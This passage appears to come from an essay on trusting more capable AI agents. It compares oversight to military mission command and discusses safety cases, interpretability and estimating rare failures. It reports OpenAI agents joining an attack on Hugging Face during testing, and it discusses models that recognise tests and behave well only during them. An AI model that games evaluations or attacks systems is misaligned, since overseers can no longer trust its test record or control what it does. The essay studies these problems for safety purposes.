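Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem of trusting a more capable successor to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that will keep to its purpose. Demski and colleagues hope that one theory of trust will eventually cover both AI systems that modify themselves and people who rely on AI, though they say the theory is far from giving practical advice. On this view, the two cases are analogous because both require confidence in another's decisions without knowing each one in advance.

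The resemblance is weaker in the grounds for that confidence. A lieutenant has had much the same training as his commander, wants to get home alive and can be court-martialled, whereas an AI agent may have none of these reasons to behave well. The lieutenant also builds his record over years of real service. A developer can run a model through thousands of simulated missions in a night and replay any of them exactly, which no army can do with an officer. But the resulting record covers only one version of the model, which the developer may replace within months, and a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them.

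Wrongly approving an AI model is more dangerous when the model is deployed as many copies. Suppose an army wrongly approves one officer in a hundred. Among 100 officers, it can expect to have one bad officer, whom the others may notice. If a developer wrongly approves one model in a hundred and deploys 100 copies of a model it has approved, the expected number of bad agents is the same, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 are bad. Copies in different situations may still act differently, as they did in July, when not all of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

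Demski and Garrabrant add a difficulty that a lieutenant rarely faces, using the example of helping a toddler who is deeply confused about the world. What the toddler wants may make no sense, and you may be able to make her seem to want almost anything by choosing which questions you ask. A far more capable agent might face the same problem with its overseer. A commander can convey her intent in a sentence because the lieutenant fills in the rest much as she would, but an agent with different concepts might fill it in differently while sincerely trying to help.

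Mission command works because armies select, train and observe people before giving them freedom. The analogy therefore seems more useful for identifying what an overseer would need than for showing that she has it.

### Safety cases and a model's internal workings

In industries such as nuclear power and railways, anyone who wants to run a dangerous system must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments that AI developers could make into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Only the argument from trustworthiness rests mainly on how the agent makes decisions.

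In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper on safety cases for frontier training. It makes sense to require safety cases during training, because an agent can do damage long before its release, as the agents that OpenAI was testing in July did. OpenAI's remedies after that incident, such as monitoring the agents' reasoning, still relied heavily on control. Graders that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible come closer to changing how it chooses, but a safety case would still have to show whether they had succeeded.

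Evidence from inside a model could help overseers decide whether to approve its design. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that appears only when a model believes it is being tested. They could suppress the pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, its good record in tests is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it doesn't, they have some evidence, which they couldn't get from the record alone, that its good behavior doesn't depend on believing it is being tested. The model might still represent that belief in another way they missed.

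The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has the more ambitious aim of estimating from a network's learned weights how often it would do something unacceptable, without first having to observe an example. If a model misbehaves once in a billion runs, a million tests have only about one chance in a thousand of revealing it, yet the model might complete a billion runs soon after release. A reliable estimate would give an overseer of neural networks some of what the floodgate agent gets from reading its successor's code. ARC says it still needs methods for making such estimates. An estimate would also hold only for a stated mix of situations, and an adaptive opponent could change that mix.
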